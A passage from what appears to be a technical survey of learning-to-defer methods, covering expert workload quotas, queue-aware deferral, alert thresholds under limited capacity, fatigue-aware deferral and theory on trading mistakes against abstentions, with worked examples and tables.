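The moving cutoff is less accurate than the best fixed rule because it sometimes sends cases from B to the expert and keeps cases from C. Its long-run system error is 9.9%, compared with 9.3% for the fixed rule. Reducing η to 0.02 lowers the error to about 9.5% or less, but the expert may then get up to 110 cases a day.

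### Learning who is good at what

The update requires a known expert advantage. Wu and colleagues estimate it as cases arrive. They keep a virtual queue for each agent, human or machine, and give each case to the agent with the highest value of estimated accuracy minus ηQ. They then observe whether that agent was right and update its accuracy estimate.

The experiments covered pairs of agents with five divisions of the work and four learning methods. The table shows how much lower the error was than with random assignment of cases in the same proportions.

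| Task | Agents | Reduction in error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | Two classifiers | 4.8 to 10.7 |
| Tumour images | Two classifiers | 4.3 to 8.0 |
| Exam questions | Two language models | 2.5 to 6.2 |
| Noisy photographs | A person and a neural network | 1.3 to 4.2 |
| Coupon offers | Two classifiers | 0.6 to 1.8 |

Random assignment is a weak baseline, and the bank and coupon classifiers differed by design because each used different features. The tumour result is more informative. Each tumour classifier was trained on images from a different hospital and was wrong on about 31% of images from a third hospital. With the work split equally, the system's error was about 23%.

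Wu and colleagues prove that with two agents and η = 0.5, the value used in these tests, neither agent can exceed its target by more than 8 cases, or 0.4 percentage points over 2,000 cases. On datasets of at least that length, the largest measured gap was 0.11 points. Their accuracy guarantee is weaker because it allows an average loss of η per case in addition to the loss from learning. At η = 0.5, that permits errors on half of all cases. Both guarantees become useful if η shrinks as the number of cases grows.

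Using the current accuracy estimates alone worked about as well as adding random variation to encourage exploration. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the workload targets, which give every agent a steady supply of cases and therefore feedback.

*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) studies a setting where experts join and leave the team, and the system learns only whether the option it chose was right. The method doesn't cap any expert's workload.

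### Saving slots under a daily quota

A hard daily quota raises a further question: is it worth using a slot now, or might a better case come later? Let v_n be the expected number of errors that one remaining slot can avoid if n cases are still to come. Then v₀ = 0 and

v_n = v_(n−1) + E[max(a(X) − v_(n−1), 0)]

The system should use its last slot if the expert advantage on the current case exceeds the value of keeping the slot. In the four-group example:

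| Cases still to come | Value of keeping the last slot | Groups worth deferring now |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | B, C and D |
| 1 | 0.069 | B and C |
| 2 | 0.099 | C |
| 9 | 0.179 | C |

If several slots remain, the value of keeping one is how much more the expert could achieve with all of them than with one fewer. The cutoff therefore rises if the system uses slots quickly and falls as the end of the day approaches.

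Suppose the expert can take 2 of every 10 cases. If the system defers the first two cases with a positive expert advantage, system error is 11.0%. Saving slots by the rule above reduces it to 10.0%. Waiting for all ten cases and then choosing the best two gives 9.9%, so deciding each case immediately by the rule adds only 0.1 percentage points of error here.

### Deferring into a queue

When experts are busy, new cases often wait instead of being turned away, and the delay is a drawback. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, study a language model that can pass questions to a queue of human experts, and they assume the experts are always right. In their experiments, the language model answers each question 20 times. The system takes the most common answer and uses the number of times it appears as the confidence level.

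The system pays for each wrong answer it gives, for each review, and for each question waiting in the queue per round. If h is the model's accuracy at a given confidence level and a wrong answer costs 1, the best rule defers when

1 − h > M

Here M is the marginal cost of deferral, which includes the review itself and all the extra waiting that the deferral causes for this question and later ones. M depends on the backlog and the time left.

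In the experiments, one question arrived per round, and the experts finished one with probability 0.35. A review cost 0.25 and waiting cost 0.03 per round. For the last question of the run, with b questions already waiting, the marginal cost works out as

M = 0.25 + 0.03 · ((b + 1)/0.35 − 1)

| Questions waiting | Defer if the model's accuracy is below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 69% |
| 2 | 52% |
| 5 | 27% |
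| 7 | 9% |
| 8 (queue full) | Never |

The deferral rate has no explicit limit, but it can't stay above 35% for long because the experts can finish only that share of the questions. The organisation still has to decide how heavily to penalise waiting, which may be as hard as deciding how heavily to penalise abstention.

The accuracies are unknown at first. The system receives the correct answer only for questions it defers, after an expert has reviewed them. If a few lucky answers make a confidence level look reliable, the system can stop deferring questions at that level and never get the feedback that would correct the mistake.

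Saketos and colleagues avoid this with an algorithm called KL-PBD, which uses the lowest accuracy still plausible given the reviews so far. For a run of 100,000 questions, it treats ten correct answers out of ten as an accuracy of only 25%, and 100 out of 100 as 87%. The system therefore defers more at first, but still takes the backlog into account.

They bound the regret, which is the extra loss compared with the best policy for someone who knows the accuracies. With K confidence levels and T questions, regret grows at most in proportion to √(KT), up to logarithmic factors. The bound on average regret per question therefore roughly halves each time the number of questions quadruples. If every accuracy is at least γ from any cutoff it has to be compared with, regret grows only as K log(T)/γ. They prove that no algorithm can do much better in general.

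The tests used two mathematics datasets and one of medical exam questions. On the medical questions, confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. Even when all 20 answers agreed, the two language models were right only 79% and 68% of the time. A system that used the confidence score without correcting it had 20 to 65 times the regret of the best learning algorithm on these questions. On the mathematics questions, where the score was more informative, the same system did about as well as KL-PBD. The best algorithm in every test was a less cautious variant of KL-PBD, with regret as low as a quarter of the original's.

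### Alerts that people may ignore

Some systems can't assign an expert's time directly. A hospital may alert patients at high risk of cancer, but some will ignore the alert, and other patients will book a screening without one. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that the best threshold for alerts then depends on both the number of screening slots and how people respond.

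In their example, 100 people have levels of need spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the algorithm ranks them perfectly. 10% of people request the service without an alert and 60% do with one. If requests exceed the number of slots, the service chooses among them at random. The table shows the total need served under three policies.

| Slots | Alert just enough people to fill the slots | Always alert the top 40% | Best policy |
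|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.0 (nobody alerted) | 7.0 | 7.1 (top 29%) |
| 20 | 14.0 (top 20%) | 14.0 | 14.2 (top 29%) |
| 40 | 26.0 (top 60%) | 21.0 | 26.0 (top 60%) |

With 10 slots, unprompted requests alone would fill the service, but they would come from people with average need. Alerts add requests from people with greater need, who then get a larger share of the slots. Alerting too many people reduces that share. Chan and colleagues prove that the best share of people to alert is the larger of the share that fills the slots and the share that maximises the average need per request.

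Filling the slots with the highest-ranked people is best if nobody can reach the expert without an alert. This is true in ordinary deferral, where the expert sees only the cases the system sends.

The result also affects the choice of model. AUC gives equal weight to a model's performance at every threshold, including thresholds that the service would never use. Chan and colleagues propose Operational AUC instead. Suppose there are ρ slots per person, the best threshold alerts a share f of people, and those alerts reach a share TPR of the people who truly need the service. If p₀ is the request rate without an alert and Δ is the increase from an alert, the measure averages

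ρ · (p₀ + Δ · TPR) / (p₀ + Δ · f)

over the capacities that the service expects to have. When the slots are full, this expression is the share of people in need who get served. It therefore selects the right model by construction, but the service has to estimate p₀, Δ and its future capacity.

They tested this on sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, by simulating hospital shifts with records from 85,160 patient encounters at eight hospitals. In each simulated shift, a physician assistant covers 200 patients and can check between 10 and 100 of them. Fixed thresholds that flagged the top 20% or 40% of patients missed up to 40% of the sepsis cases that the best threshold would have caught.

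A widely available commercial model had an AUC of 0.826, and a model the team trained had an AUC of 0.806. When the assistant could check only 10 to 30 patients, the team's model caught 13% more cases on average, and up to 23% more, despite its lower AUC. Operational AUC ranked the models correctly at those capacities.

The study did not change any patient's care, and its response rates of 10% and 60% came from consulting a clinician. The simulation also assumes that, without an alert, staff are equally likely to check on sick and healthy patients. If colleagues already draw the assistant's attention mainly to sick patients, checks made without an alert waste fewer slots, and a better threshold would probably help less.

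### Experts who tire

An expert's accuracy can also change during a session. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) models an expert who improves while warming up and then gets worse as cases accumulate. Its method, FALCON, treats deferral as a constrained Markov decision process, in which each decision changes the situation for the next one and a running total must stay within limits. The state is the current image and the number of cases the expert has already handled.

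FALCON maximises the number of correct decisions while keeping the expert's workload between a lower and an upper bound. Each bound has a multiplier that grows during training while the system violates that bound. For a coverage of about 40%, for example, the bounds on the deferred share were 55% and 65%.

The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-100, averaged over all coverages, when every method trained on the same fatigue pattern used in the test.

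| Expert's accuracy | Best earlier method | FALCON |
|---|---|---|
| Stays high | 78.8% | 79.6% |
| Normal fatigue | 73.1% | 76.9% |
| Rapid fatigue | 67.4% | 72.4% |

In a test with varied fatigue patterns on four datasets, FALCON led by 0.9 to 3.0 percentage points.

These gains are harder to interpret than they look because the experts are simulated, and their chance of error depends only on how many cases they have handled, not on the image. So for a given number of deferrals in a session, the expected number of correct human answers is the same whichever images the expert gets, and in whatever order. The best images to defer are those the model is most likely to get wrong. FALCON's lead at equal coverage must therefore come from a better choice of images, a better classifier or a steadier number of deferrals per session, not from saving hard images for a fresh expert.

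Fatigue affects how many cases to defer. Suppose a session has 100 cases with the usual mix of groups, and the expert's error is 5% on the first deferred case and rises by half a percentage point with each further one. Deferring the model's riskiest cases reduces expected errors for the first 30, since the expert's error on the thirtieth is 19.5% and the model's is 25%. The next case comes from group B, where the model's error is only 10% and the expert's would be 20%. If the expert's error rises by a full point per case instead, deferral stops helping after about 20 cases. A 30% cap would be harmless because the system could leave part of it unused, but a 30% quota would add 0.45 expected errors per session compared with stopping at 20.

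A fixed fraction is therefore a poor measure of workload for an expert who tires. A 20% limit means 20 cases in a session of 100 and 100 cases in a session of 500. Zhang and colleagues cite a radiologist who made a serious misdiagnosis on a day with 162 cases, when a typical day had about 50. A cap on the number of cases per session would limit the workload more directly, and the fraction would then depend on how many cases arrive. FALCON's lower bound can even reduce accuracy, since it may force the system to hand cases to an expert who has become less reliable than the model.

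The right cap also depends on how experts recover. In the simulation, a break during a session has no effect, and a night's rest restores the expert completely. The fatigue curves have some support from a study in which radiologists' recall fell from 78% to 66% over 100 mammogram readings. FALCON also performed best when the simulated experts followed the curve from that study, but nobody has yet tested it with real experts at work.

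### Counting abstentions against mistakes

*Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, 2010), part of an older line of theory, studies how many times a learner needs to abstain if it may make only a fixed number of mistakes. The learner sees inputs one at a time and either predicts a label or says "I don't know". The classic mistake-bound model is the special case in which the learner may never say "I don't know", and the KWIK ("knows what it knows") model is the case in which it may never make a mistake.

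Suppose there are two labels, one of N candidate rules is always right, and the learner finds out the correct label after each input. If the learner always follows the majority of the remaining candidates, each mistake eliminates at least half of them, so it makes at most log₂ N mistakes. If it must never make a mistake, it has to abstain whenever the remaining candidates disagree, and in the worst case each abstention eliminates only one.

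A short counting argument covers the cases in between. If k mistakes are allowed, the learner abstains whenever at least N^(k/(k+1)) candidates disagree with the majority. Each abstention then eliminates at least that many, so there can be at most N^(1/(k+1)) abstentions. Otherwise the learner follows the majority. If this turns out to be a mistake, fewer than N^(k/(k+1)) candidates remain, and the learner repeats the procedure with k − 1 mistakes left. The total number of abstentions is at most

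(k + 1) · N^(1/(k+1))

For a million candidate rules:

| Mistakes allowed | Abstentions needed, at most |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 300 |
| 5 | 60 |

Sayedi and colleagues give an algorithm for finite sets of rules that minimises the worst-case number of abstentions for a given number of mistakes, but it is too slow to use on large sets.

Allowing a learner its first mistake reduces the number of abstentions more than allowing any later one. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) describes a search for the one positive example among 2ⁿ possible inputs. A learner that may never be wrong can need 2ⁿ − 1 abstentions, which is over a million for n = 20, while one that always answers "negative" until it finds the positive example makes one mistake and never abstains.

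These bounds limit the total number of abstentions, so the abstention rate falls towards zero as more cases arrive. Such a fall is realistic only if some candidate rule is always right. When the labels are partly random, as they may be in group D, some cases stay uncertain however much the learner has seen. *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (2016) develops a measure of how complex a set of rules is for a learner that can both err and abstain. Later work credits the same line of research with exploring the case where no rule is perfect.

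*Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (2021) studies a setting closer to deferral in practice, where the learner receives the correct label only when it abstains. Abstaining therefore provides feedback as well as preventing errors. The learner is compared with a rule that may abstain regularly but makes few mistakes. In the related problem of label-efficient prediction, where the learner has to request each label, requests and excess mistakes can't both grow more slowly than T^(2/3) over T cases. For a million cases, this is on the order of 10,000 requests, or 1%.
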